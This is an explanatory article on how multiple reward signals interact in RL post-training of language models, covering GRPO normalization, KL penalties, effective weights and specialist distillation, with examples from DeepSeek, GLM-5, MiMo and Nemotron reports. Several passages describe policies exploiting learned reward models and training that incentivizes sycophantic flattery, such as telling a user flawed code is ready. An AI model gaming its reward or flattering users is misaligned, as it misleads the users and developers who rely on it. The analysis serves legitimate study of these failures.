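# How multiple reward signals interact in the post-training of frontier language models

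## How post-training turns several scores into one update

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. It turns a model that continues documents into one that answers questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, before any post-training, produces George W. Bush's name, followed by a governor, a senator, an executive order and scraps of web metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

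Developers post-train language models mainly with two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example responses that people or other models wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, which are then scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from several sources at once, such as a model of human preferences, a set of automatic tests, a written rubric, and a record of what users liked. Even when each of these signals is reasonable alone, together they can teach a behavior that nobody wanted, partly because training combines the scores into one number per response.

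### One prompt, four responses

Suppose a user pastes in a short program that sorts customer records and asks whether it is ready to release. The program works, except that it crashes on an empty list. During reinforcement learning, the model (called the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible response) answers this prompt several times, and each answer is a rollout. This example uses four rollouts, but real runs use more. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the algorithm described below, sampled 64 per question, and the company's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sampled 16.

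Then the reward components score each rollout. They come in four main kinds:

- A reward model is a model that developers train on human or AI judgments, usually of which response in a pair is better. It might give a clear, friendly code review 0.8 and a curt one 0.4.
- A rubric grader is a language model that checks a response against written criteria, such as "points out the crash on an empty list".
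- A rule-based reward is a score that an ordinary program computes. It could run the corrected code against a set of tests and return 1 for a pass, or subtract something when the answer exceeds 500 words.
- A user-feedback reward derives from what people do in the product, such as pressing thumbs-up. Lambert also counts implicit reactions, like regenerating an answer or closing the tab. No user reads a training rollout, so a developer would normally train a model on past reactions and use its predictions.

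The simplest way to combine the components is to add them up:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is one component's score for the rollout, and each w is its nominal weight, the coefficient that the developer chose. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives this formula for combining reward models, such as one that scores factual accuracy and another that scores completeness. The sum does not preserve the individual scores. A rollout can total 0.7 because it catches the bug but has a blunt tone, or because it misses the bug but has a charming tone, and the training algorithm treats both the same way from this point on.

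The total still says little about what to do with a rollout, because 0.7 might be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. The algorithm needs an advantage, a number that tells it how strongly to reinforce or discourage each rollout. Older methods estimate a baseline for this with a second network, which developers have to train and store alongside the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method from *DeepSeekMath*, takes the baseline from the other answers to the same prompt:

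Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Take a single reward and suppose that the four rollouts score 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15. The mean is 0.50. The deviations from it are 0.35, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.35, which gives a standard deviation of 0.25. Dividing yields advantages of 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Training therefore pushes the first response up hard and the last one down equally hard, and barely touches the middle two. (This divides the squared deviations by four. Some software divides by three instead, and the outer advantages shrink to about ±1.21. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the policy update, lists this convention among the things on which the estimate depends, and includes a small constant in the denominator so that a group of identical scores does not cause division by zero.)

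Two properties of this calculation matter a good deal later. The advantage is relative, so a bad answer gets reinforced if the other three are worse, and a prompt on which all four rollouts score the same teaches nothing. And the size of the gaps drops out. Had the scores been 0.535, 0.505, 0.495 and 0.465, a tenth of the original spread, the advantages would have come out the same apart from that small constant. If all four answers to the code question catch the bug and pass the tests, whatever small differences remain, perhaps in tone or length, get stretched to full size. (With several rewards, normalization can also change how much each one counts.)

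GRPO adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. It limits each step by clipping: once a response's probability has moved past a set margin in the intended direction, the objective gives no further incentive to move it that way. *DeepSeekMath* describes the standard version with one score per response, in which every token (a word or part of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the winning code review opened with a compliment and then identified the bug, the update makes both the compliment and the diagnosis more probable. Over many rollouts, this should average out for features unrelated to the score, but features that accompany high scores keep getting reinforced whether or not they caused them. The problem is probably worse for models that act over many steps with tools, since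 Lambert describes setups in which a whole sequence of actions earns a single reward at the end.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 training steps with 512 rollouts each, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. That makes about 5.3 million scored responses, so even a slight bias in the rewards, if consistent, has many chances to affect the model's behavior.

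### The KL penalty

Developers usually add a cost for moving too far. The policy at the start of reinforcement learning already has useful abilities, and unrestrained pursuit of the score could wreck them. So the objective becomes

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the reference is a frozen copy of an earlier model, often the one from which the run began. The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) takes responses that the current policy writes and averages the logarithm of how much more probable they are under the policy than under the reference. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of these methods, take this objective as their common starting point.

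For a fixed reward, Xiao and Zhu derive the policy that this objective would favor if training could optimize it perfectly:

ideal probability of a response = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Put the weighted sum R in place of the reward and the exponential splits into a product, exp(w₁r₁/β) × exp(w₂r₂/β) and so on. Each component multiplies the probability of a response by its own factor. A response that gains a little from every component can therefore end up well ahead of one that does very well on a single component and gains nothing elsewhere. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, though the direction of the pull is the same.

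The penalty gives some protection against unwanted habits, but it doesn't target them specifically. It discourages every departure from the reference, including wanted ones, and the model can still learn an unwanted habit that adds little divergence and is steadily rewarded. Settings also vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, or about 25 times over 10,400 steps. The penalty then limits how far the model moves between replacements, but the model's total distance from the starting point can keep growing.

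### Scores that stand in for something else

Each component is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, which is something like "a good answer". Training maximizes the proxy, and when it does so to the point that the quality behind the proxy declines, the result is overoptimization. Lambert describes how this typically looks: the reward keeps rising through the run, while quality on independent evaluations rises for a time, peaks and then falls. He distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized model earns better scores on new prompts too, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

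Lambert's list of symptoms includes stock phrases, hedging, over-apologizing and sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. In the running example, a sycophantic reviewer would tell the user that the program is ready to release.

To limit overoptimization, DeepSeek's engineers did not use learned reward models for mathematics and code, because in their experience such models are prone to exploitation during large-scale reinforcement learning. They did use them for general prompts, where no program can check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to the same exploitation.

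Mixing rewards is one of the standard defenses. Xiao and Zhu recommend combining several reward models because no single one captures the true objective and a combination should come closer, though they also say that no fully satisfactory solution exists. This argument depends on the models having different errors. If one model overrates long answers and another underrates them, the sum is better than either. But if a preference model and a thumbs-up predictor both overrate agreeable answers, adding the second as a safeguard makes the error larger.

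### Where the signals meet

Reward signals can be combined in the score of one response, in the parameters of one model, or across a sequence of training stages. A mixture can fail in any of these three ways of combining signals. The training of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, used all three.

Reward signals interact most visibly when several of them score the same response. On reasoning problems, R1-Zero's rollouts earned one reward for a correct answer and another, equally weighted, for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. The resulting model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1 DeepSeek added a third reward, equal to the proportion of words in the target language. DeepSeek ran an ablation to isolate this reward's effect and found that it slightly lowered performance, but kept it because people find the output easier to read.

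Trades can also happen without anyone intending them. In the code review example, suppose two rollouts are identical except that one opens by praising the user's work. The praise raises the preference model's score by 0.10 (weight 1) and the predicted thumbs-up by 0.30 (weight 0.5), lowers the length-rule score by 0.02 (weight 1), and doesn't change the test or rubric scores. The weighted total favors praise by 0.10 + 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.23, which is the net incentive for the behavior. These numbers are invented, but in general the combined reward can favor a behavior, such as flattery, that no component was meant to reward.

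Two reward signals can also interact when no response receives both, because they train the same model. In R1's final reinforcement learning stage, rule-based rewards scored responses to reasoning prompts, and learned reward models scored responses to general prompts. Each general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and each set had its own reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* writes the total reward as a sum of reasoning, general and language terms, although not every response received every term. An update from a safety prompt changes the same parameters that later produce a reply about mathematics.

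Training on one kind of prompt is known to affect a model's behavior on others, often for the better. DeepSeek trained its earlier mathematics model with reinforcement learning only on questions in the style of two English-language benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and *DeepSeekMath* reports gains on every benchmark it tested, including those outside that training data. Lambert mentions a milder case, in which reinforcement learning on mathematics left Tülu 3's other abilities intact. Habits of style can probably transfer in the same way as skills, though neither result shows this. How much a component shapes the model therefore depends on the share of prompts it applies to and the number of steps for which it stays switched on, as well as its weight in the formula.

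The last way to combine rewards is across training stages, with the reward from one stage shaping the training data for the next. Near the end of R1's first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek sampled responses from the model, filtered them and used the ones that passed as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Lambert puts the resulting dataset at about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. Choosing the best outputs in this way is called rejection sampling, and it converts a reward into training data. This matters because supervised fine-tuning is less discriminating than reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues explain that it gives every token of every example the same positive weight and has no term that penalizes any output. If a reward in the first stage encouraged a verbal tic and the filter did not check for it, fine-tuning teaches the model the tic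 along with the rest of the answer.

Newer recipes use a variant of this approach. Lambert describes how several developers now train separate specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then merge their skills into one final model by distillation. In distillation, a student model is trained to match its teachers. He counts nine specialists for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and more than ten for both DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The student can inherit behaviors from different specialists even if their rewards were never used in the same training run.

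How a developer should look for the cause of an unwanted habit depends on which of the three routes produced it. If several components reward the habit in the same response, the developer can identify them by comparing the component scores of responses with and without it. If the habit has spread from other prompts, the scores on the affected prompts may contain no evidence of the cause. If it arrived through training data, the component responsible may no longer be part of the run the developer is inspecting.

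## What published training recipes reveal about blended rewards

Companies that release their models' parameters often publish technical reports on how they trained those models. These reports are the best public evidence of what a production blend contains. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe the reward components in some detail but rarely give the weight of each one.

### What goes into a blend

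Recent recipes generally use programs to score whatever programs can check, and language models to score most of the rest. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three kinds of reward used across more than 20 tasks. Rules check things such as format. When a reference answer is available, a language model compares the response with it. A reward model trained on human preferences covers a broader range of prompts, and Alibaba credits it with making Qwen3 more engaging and helpful.

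Z.ai, another Chinese developer, describes a similar mixture in *GLM-5* (2026) and names the weakness of each part. Rules are precise but cover only criteria that someone can write down explicitly. Outcome reward models give steady scores and train efficiently, but the policy can learn to exploit superficial patterns that they reward. Generative reward models, which are language models that evaluate a response much as a rubric grader does, are harder to exploit but less consistent. Z.ai blends the three so that each compensates for the others' weaknesses. How well this works again depends on how much their errors differ, which *GLM-5* doesn't measure.

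Several recipes include a length penalty, presumably because graders tend to favor longer answers. For reasoning and agent tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty, and a reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, it uses a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt. The developer StepFun instead builds the length penalty into the grader. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference and gives a confidence score, which is lowered if the response is too long. The reward is a win rate derived from that score. DeepSeek can log its length penalty separately, but a StepFun engineer who sees only the final win rate can't tell whether a response lost reward for its quality or its length.

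The recipes also differ in whether more than one reward signal scores the same response. Nvidia changed its approach within a year. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained on all its environments (sets of tasks, each with its own scoring) at once for the first time, and described reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on a learned preference model, as a separate part of the process. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), human feedback still had its own late stage. By October 2026, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia was running both kinds of training jointly and sending each sample to the verifier or reward model for its environment. No coefficient then has to balance a preference score against a test result. Their relative influence depends mainly on how many samples each one scores and how large the resulting updates are.

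The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describe separating rewards further, by training specialist models under separate rewards and then merging the models.

| Recipe | Reward components | How they combine | Weights | Do components share prompts? | Interaction the developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Correctness, format, language consistency; reward models for helpfulness and safety | Sum | Correctness and format equal; other terms added without coefficients | Language reward applies everywhere; helpfulness and safety never meet | Language reward costs some performance; long training on preferences invites exploitation |
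| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Outcome, length and language rewards; generative reward model with a rubric per prompt | One mixed stage | None given | Yes, on reasoning and agent tasks | Training in successive stages causes forgetting |
| *GLM-5* | Pass-or-fail judges for reasoning; rules, outcome and generative reward models for general prompts | Successive stages, then distillation | None given | One judge per domain and source in reasoning; unspecified for general prompts | Later stages erode earlier skills; model-written data breeds a "model-like" style |
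| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Programs and a language-model judge for correctness; rubrics for helpfulness and safety | Specialists, then distillation with an outcome reward | A symbol without a value | Yes, teacher signal and outcome reward during distillation | Other ways of merging trade off capabilities |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules and tests; generative reward model with rubrics; length penalties | Specialists, then distillation | Symbols without values | Yes, within a specialist | Mixed reinforcement learning degrades performance |
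| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Verifiers and reward models | One joint stage | One scorer per sample, so no coefficient between them | No | Nvidia's earlier *Nemotron 3 Super* cites regressions on individual tasks as a reason to mix |

### DeepSeek-R1: one reward added, another held back

DeepSeek trained R1 by alternating two rounds of fine-tuning with two of reinforcement learning. The first round of fine-tuning used several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The engineers added two of the rewards in response to side effects they had noticed.

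R1's training included a language-consistency reward to remedy R1-Zero's mixing of languages. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an ablation of this reward on a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, that model drifted steadily away from using a single language. With it, the language stayed stable and mathematics scores were comparable, but coding scores dropped slightly. The size of this trade-off in R1 itself is unknown.

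DeepSeek later found that a training choice outside the reward also affects language consistency, so comparing only the reward components would miss it. When a model generates rollouts, the software can exclude the least probable tokens at each step. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that applying the same exclusion during the update helped keep the language consistent.

DeepSeek used the helpfulness reward only in the last 400 steps, although it had built the reward model carefully. For the training data, it had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of answers four times, with their order assigned at random. It kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference, and kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers comparable across the dataset so that the reward model would not simply learn to prefer long ones. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary of each response, to interfere less with the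 reasoning before it, while the safety model scored both. But if the training algorithm assigns one advantage to a whole rollout, as standard GRPO does, the helpfulness score still affects how the reasoning is updated.

DeepSeek's R1 report describes a policy that exploited the helpfulness reward model. In one run, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. The helpfulness model's training prompts contained no reasoning questions, so the damage appeared on a kind of problem outside its training. This is the report's most direct sign that one reward can harm performance in another reward's domain, but the evidence is a plot of two curves from a single run, which doesn't rule out other causes.

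### GLM-5: three goals and a repair stage

Z.ai trained GLM-5 with a separate reinforcement learning stage for each goal. After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general conversation. A final distillation stage restored skills that had weakened during the earlier stages.

The reasoning stage mixes mathematics, science, code and tool-use problems in roughly equal shares. Each domain and data source has its own judge, which returns a pass or a fail. For mathematics and science, Z.ai selected problems that its previous model solved rarely or never but that stronger models could solve. *GLM-5* reports stable gains in all four domains. It seems that pass-or-fail rewards for related skills can be combined in one training run without serious conflict, at least as measured by benchmark scores.

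Z.ai also removed the KL penalty from this stage to speed up improvement. DeepSeek similarly found in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that different domains benefit from different penalties, and that mathematics can do better with a weak one or none. The penalty then does little or nothing to restrain odd verbal habits that a model picks up while solving math problems.

The agent stage again relies on outcomes that a program can verify, using more than 10,000 software engineering environments built from real projects. The general stage is harder because its goals can conflict. Z.ai wants correct answers, what it calls emotional intelligence (empathetic, insightful and natural-sounding replies), and quality specific to each task, such as translation or role-play. It describes correctness as a prerequisite for the other goals, since a polished answer with a factual error can mislead the user.

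*GLM-5* does not give the formula for combining the rewards, which determines whether training follows that priority. A plain weighted sum would not guarantee it. In an invented example, correctness has a weight of 1 and emotional intelligence a weight of 0.5. If a warmer answer scores 0.5 higher on emotional intelligence but 0.2 lower on correctness because of a small error, the total changes by 0.25 − 0.20 = +0.05, so training favors the warmer, less accurate answer. A gate that withheld all credit for warmth until the answer passed a correctness check would prevent this, so the same stated priorities can produce opposite incentives under the two formulas.

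Z.ai's engineers also observed that optimizing on model-generated responses alone tends to produce recognizably artificial writing, often verbose or formulaic, so they added answers by human experts as anchors. The report doesn't identify which grader encourages the artificial style, or whether all of them do.

The last stage addresses what Z.ai calls the cumulative degradation of earlier abilities. The final checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from earlier stages become teachers, and the model trains on prompts from each teacher's training set, mixed in "appropriate proportions". Z.ai says this recovers lost skills quickly, but its description of the stage gives no before-and-after scores. This stage could also undo part of the general stage. The teacher for a mathematics prompt may be a checkpoint from before Z.ai trained the model for natural-sounding prose, in which case the model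 would learn that checkpoint's style along with its reasoning.

### Training specialists and merging them

Developers disagree about whether to mix rewards or keep them apart, and DeepSeek has argued for both. For V3.2, it merged reasoning, agent and conversational training into a single reinforcement learning stage, arguing that training in successive stages risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company has since replaced this mixed stage entirely, and lists mixed reinforcement learning among the techniques that often degrade performance. Nvidia has moved toward more mixing over roughly the same period. Neither company backs its explanation with a controlled comparison of the two designs. Developers can also separate stages for reasons unrelated to rewards. Nvidia gave software engineering its own stage in *Nemotron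 3 Super* because its rollouts take much longer to generate and would have delayed the rest.

DeepSeek already used specialist models in V3.2, where they generated training examples for the final model, which then went through mixed reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports that models trained on those examples performed only marginally worse than the specialists, and that the later reinforcement learning closed the gap. In V4, the final model instead learns directly from the specialists through on-policy distillation, and the objective for that stage contains no task reward.

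On-policy distillation works as follows. The student model writes a response to a prompt. A teacher then processes the same response and assigns a probability to each token, given everything before it. In the simplest version, the advantage of a token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.05 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the advantage is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3, and training makes the token more probable. If the teacher's probability is a tenth of the student's, the advantage is about −2.3. This comparison replaces the one between rollouts, so Z.ai needed only one response per prompt in the last stage of *GLM-5*. DeepSeek found the single-token version noisy and often unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

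Training separate specialists appeals to developers with many rewards because they never have to add scores of different kinds together. They don't need to set how much warmth counts relative to passing tests, for example, if conversation and mathematics have separate specialists. When the specialists are later combined, each one's learned preferences take the form of probabilities over tokens.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* has the most informative published measurements of how well this works. It gives scores on 12 benchmarks for the student before distillation, the best available teacher, and the student after distillation. The distilled student beat the best teacher on eight of them, usually by a small margin. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, for instance, it scored 94.1 against the teacher's 93.9. It scored less than a point below the teacher on two others, GPQA-Diamond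 and SWE-Bench Verified. Those two gaps could easily be noise, and the table has no error bars.

The other two results are harder to dismiss. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the teacher scored 51.7 and the student rose only from 42.5 to 45.4, closing about a third of the gap. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers, the student's score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. The best teacher in that case was the student itself before distillation, so by this measure the merger made it a worse writer. The same procedure raised its score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts from 50.0 to 54.1. Xiaomi says the method combines skills "without the traditional trade-offs" and preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. Its own table doesn't support a claim that broad, and it can't show which teacher or reward caused the loss in writing.

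Recipes also differ on whether to reintroduce a reward during the merger. Xiaomi does so by default:

advantage = log(teacher's probability / student's probability) + α × outcome-reward advantage

The formula doesn't specify the value of α. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey that covers Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5, says the extra term keeps the student from being limited by any single teacher's ability. According to the survey, MiMo-V2.5 also uses a frozen copy of the student as a teacher for prompts where the other teachers would push the student toward unfamiliar outputs. This works much like a KL penalty applied only to selected prompts. But adding the outcome reward brings back part of the original difficulty, because α has to balance two quantities with different scales. The recipe in *Motif 3* (2026), which merges seven specialists, avoids this by turning off the environment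 rewards. It also omits the KL penalty toward a reference model.

Specialists can still conflict under all these designs. Suppose the user from the previous section asks whether a program is ready to release, and a coding specialist would open with a compliment 5% of the time while a conversation specialist would do so 80% of the time. The student learns to flatter rarely if the training system classifies the request as coding, and often if it classifies it as conversation.

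Consulting both teachers on the same prompt doesn't remove the problem either. *DeepSeek-V4* writes its objective as a weighted sum of divergences from all the specialists, though it says that the student learns selectively from the relevant one. If two teachers did count equally on this prompt, the ideal student would offer the compliment about 31% of the time. (The geometric means of the teachers' probabilities are 0.20 for the compliment and about 0.44 against it, which are then rescaled to sum to 1.) *SMOPD* (2026), a proposed research method for training with several rewards, instead averages the teachers' probabilities with equal weights, so its distillation target would be 42.5%. Both figures are compromises that follow from the choice of formula, not from a judgment about how much praise is appropriate. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026)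 notes that someone still has to decide which teacher is relevant, how much weight it gets, and what happens when the behaviors of different domains conflict.

Distillation also can't resolve a conflict within a specialist. In V4, specialists for different reasoning modes are trained with different length penalties, so each reaches its own compromise between thoroughness and brevity before the merger. The student learns that compromise, along with any habits the specialist picked up in training. If a teacher is ten times as likely as the student to produce a stock phrase, the phrase gets an advantage of 2.3, the same as a correct proof step with the same probability ratio.

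In V4, DeepSeek also stopped using conventional reward models, which return only a number, on tasks that a program can't check. The policy now grades responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring highly robust and requires few human annotations. But a model that grades with the same parameters it writes with may well give high scores to its own mannerisms, and there is often no other check on style. This is an inference from the design, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports no test of it.

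### What the recipes leave out

The most obvious omission from published recipes is how the signals are weighted. R1's recipe comes closest to disclosing the weights, but even its plain sum doesn't show how much each component counted, because differences in scale can matter more than the coefficients. For V4, DeepSeek says only that each teacher's weight depends on its relative importance.

Some reports give task counts, which are partial evidence of how much each reward influenced training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists about 85,000 agent tasks, 59% of them for search, and Xiaomi lists 320,000, 47% of them for search. These counts suggest that the search verifiers had considerable influence on the agent training. But they don't show how often the developers sampled each task, or how the volume of agent tasks compared with that of ordinary conversation.

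Developers also tend to describe a problem only once they have a solution to present. Z.ai mentions formulaic writing when it introduces the human-written answers, and DeepSeek mentions the faults of mixed reinforcement learning when introducing its replacement. The plot of R1's helpfulness reward is valuable partly because it shows a failed run. Companies rarely report the other blends they tried and abandoned, which would be the best evidence of how components interact.

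Few published ablations test individual components, and those few are narrow. Besides DeepSeek's test of the language reward, StepFun reports two in *Step 3.5 Flash*. Model-based verifiers for science and mathematics beat a standard answer-checking program by 2.0% on average over 450 steps, and MetaRM, an addition to the generative reward model, improved every benchmark by 0.5% to 3% over 200 steps. Both tests compare a better grader with a worse one, so they provide little evidence about how the grader interacts with the rest of the blend. Xiaomi's report compares training on outcome rewards alone, distillation alone, and the two together, but only on mathematics and code. None of these experiments measures flattery or verbal tics, so a component could introduce either without lowering any reported score.

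These recipes are only indirect evidence about closed laboratories such as OpenAI. Any company that wants one model to solve problems and hold conversations has to combine checkable rewards with learned ones. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Nvidia all warn that training for one purpose can come at the expense of another, and DeepSeek and Z.ai also warn that policies exploit learned reward models. Closed laboratories probably face the same problems. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies that publish recipes borrow from one another and mostly use GRPO or close variants.

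Open recipes reveal much less about the details of how closed laboratories train their models. No recipe in the table lists a reward based on user feedback, the kind of signal at issue in the GPT-4o update. Closed laboratories may also use components, weights or merging methods that no open developer has described. The published recipes can therefore show that a proposed explanation of an OpenAI model's behavior is plausible, but only OpenAI's own records can establish which signals it combined.

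## How scale and normalization change each reward's influence

A reward's effective weight is its actual influence on the policy's updates. It depends on both the reward's nominal weight and how much its scores vary among the rollouts that the algorithm compares. For example, if the rollouts are four code reviews and a politeness model gives each one a 0.9, the politeness reward adds nothing to any review's advantage, whether its nominal weight is 1 or 100.

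### Spread counts as much as the coefficient

Under GRPO, the effective weight has a simple form. Rearranging the formula for the advantage gives

advantage = (w₁σ₁/σ_R) · z₁ + (w₂σ₂/σ_R) · z₂ + …

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the first reward within the group, σ_R is the standard deviation of the weighted total, and z₁ is the number of standard deviations by which a rollout's first reward exceeds the group average. The fraction in front of each z is that reward's effective weight on that prompt. Doubling a reward's standard deviation therefore has the same effect as doubling its nominal weight.

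The denominator σ_R depends on all the rewards at once. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from a standard identity:

variance of R = sum of the covariances of all pairs of rewards

Covariance measures how much two rewards rise and fall together, and a reward's covariance with itself is its variance. When two weighted rewards are added, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance.

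The paper's example has four rollouts and three rewards. The first two rewards are almost perfectly correlated (0.98). The third is only weakly correlated with either (0.11) but varies on a much larger scale, and its variance of 14.17 makes up about 91% of the total of 15.55. The effective weights, which the paper doesn't list but which can be calculated from these figures, are 0.95 for the third reward and 0.11 for each of the others. The training code adds the three scores without weighting them, so a developer reading it would see three equal rewards, even though the third has about nine times the influence of either of the others.

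The 91% figure describes only the denominator, which is the same for every rollout in the group. The denominator scales all of the group's advantages equally, so it can't favor one reward over another. The imbalance between rewards comes from the numerator, where the third reward's deviations are larger. This distinction matters for the remedies below because some change the balance between rewards, while others change only the balance between prompts.

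A translation experiment shows how badly a difference in spread between rewards can distort training. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Chinese, using the unweighted sum of an accuracy reward and a readability reward. Before training, 14.7% of the model's outputs were not in Chinese. After GRPO, 68.7% were not. The readability reward varied more than the accuracy reward, and text in another language could score as very readable. The same thing happened with Japanese. In one example, the GRPO-trained model produced an easy English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A model trained with their alternative method produced real Japanese that scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total 0.47 lower.

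When Ichihara and colleagues gave each reward the same spread before adding them, non-Chinese output fell to 5.6%. Removing the standard deviation from GRPO didn't help (the rate was 70.7%), as one would expect if the cause lies in the numerator of the advantage. A large penalty for using the wrong language cut the rate to 1.2% under ordinary GRPO, but a developer can only add such a penalty after noticing the problem.

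### Adding a reward dilutes the others

The covariance identity also shows how adding a new reward affects an existing one. The following calculation uses invented scores and does not come from any of the papers.

Suppose a grader checks how well four code reviews explain the crash on an empty list and gives them the scores from the first section, 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15. These scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and on their own they give advantages of 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. The developer then adds a predicted thumbs-up with the same nominal weight, which scores the same four reviews 0.55, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.45. These scores also have a standard deviation of 0.25 and are uncorrelated with the grader's, so the total has a variance of 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.354.

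The first review's grader score is still 0.35 above average, but dividing by 0.354 instead of 0.25 means this contributes 0.99 to the advantage instead of 1.4. The grader's effective weight has fallen from 1 to 1/√2, or about 0.71, although its nominal weight hasn't changed. The new advantages are 1.13, −0.85, 0.85 and −1.13. The third review, which the grader alone would have mildly discouraged, now gets strong reinforcement because users would probably like it. With four uncorrelated rewards of equal spread and weight, each would have an effective weight of 1/√4 = 0.5.

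This dilution comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting only the mean would leave the grader's contribution at 0.35, though the update would still depend on both rewards. OpenAI has said that new signals weakened the influence of its primary reward in the April 2025 GPT-4o update. Dilution is one way this could happen without anyone lowering that reward's weight.

When two rewards mostly measure the same thing, each has more influence on the final advantage than a third reward with the same weight and spread. Suppose a blend contains a preference model, a thumbs-up predictor and a rubric that penalizes flattery, all with equal weight and spread. If the three are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 0.58 with the advantage. If only the first two are correlated, at 0.9, because both favor agreeable answers, their correlations with the advantage rise to 0.87 and the rubric's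 falls to 0.46.

Sometimes this overlap is built into the rewards. Hu and colleagues train coding models with a seven-component reward, one of which adds 0.60 for passing every test. A program that passes must also have valid syntax, compile and run, which earn another 0.05, 0.05 and 0.25. It therefore scores at least 0.95 more than a program that doesn't parse.

### When different scores give the same advantage

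Adding rewards before normalizing them also loses information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, shows this with groups of two rollouts scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. In one group, the first rollout meets neither criterion and the second meets one, so the totals are (0, 1). In another, the second rollout meets both, so the totals are (0, 2). GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71, so the update doesn't reflect that the second rollout met twice as many criteria in the (0, 2) group.

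Liu and colleagues address this by normalizing each reward separately within the group, then adding the results. In the (0, 1) group, only one reward differs between the rollouts, so the advantages remain −0.71 and 0.71. In the (0, 2) group, both rewards differ and each contributes 0.71, so the advantages become −1.41 and 1.41. (With the convention used for the code reviews, the values would be ±1 and ±2.) Nominal weights multiply the normalized scores, so a reward's original scale no longer matters, but they found that changing the weights still didn't always change behavior as intended.

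A last step normalizes the summed advantages again, this time across the whole batch of prompts. This keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards, and some runs without it failed to converge. But it also means that adding rewards still dilutes each one, even though they are normalized separately. Four uncorrelated rewards of equal weight end up with an effective weight of about 0.5 each. Ichihara and colleagues prove that in their own method, which also normalizes each reward separately, each of K uncorrelated rewards has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage.

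Normalizing each reward separately doesn't recover every lost distinction either. Liu and colleagues describe three rollouts, where the first two meet only one criterion and the third meets only the other. Each rollout's rewards total 1, so GRPO learns nothing from them. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero, because the two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites and cancel, although the paper says the advantages would be nonzero.

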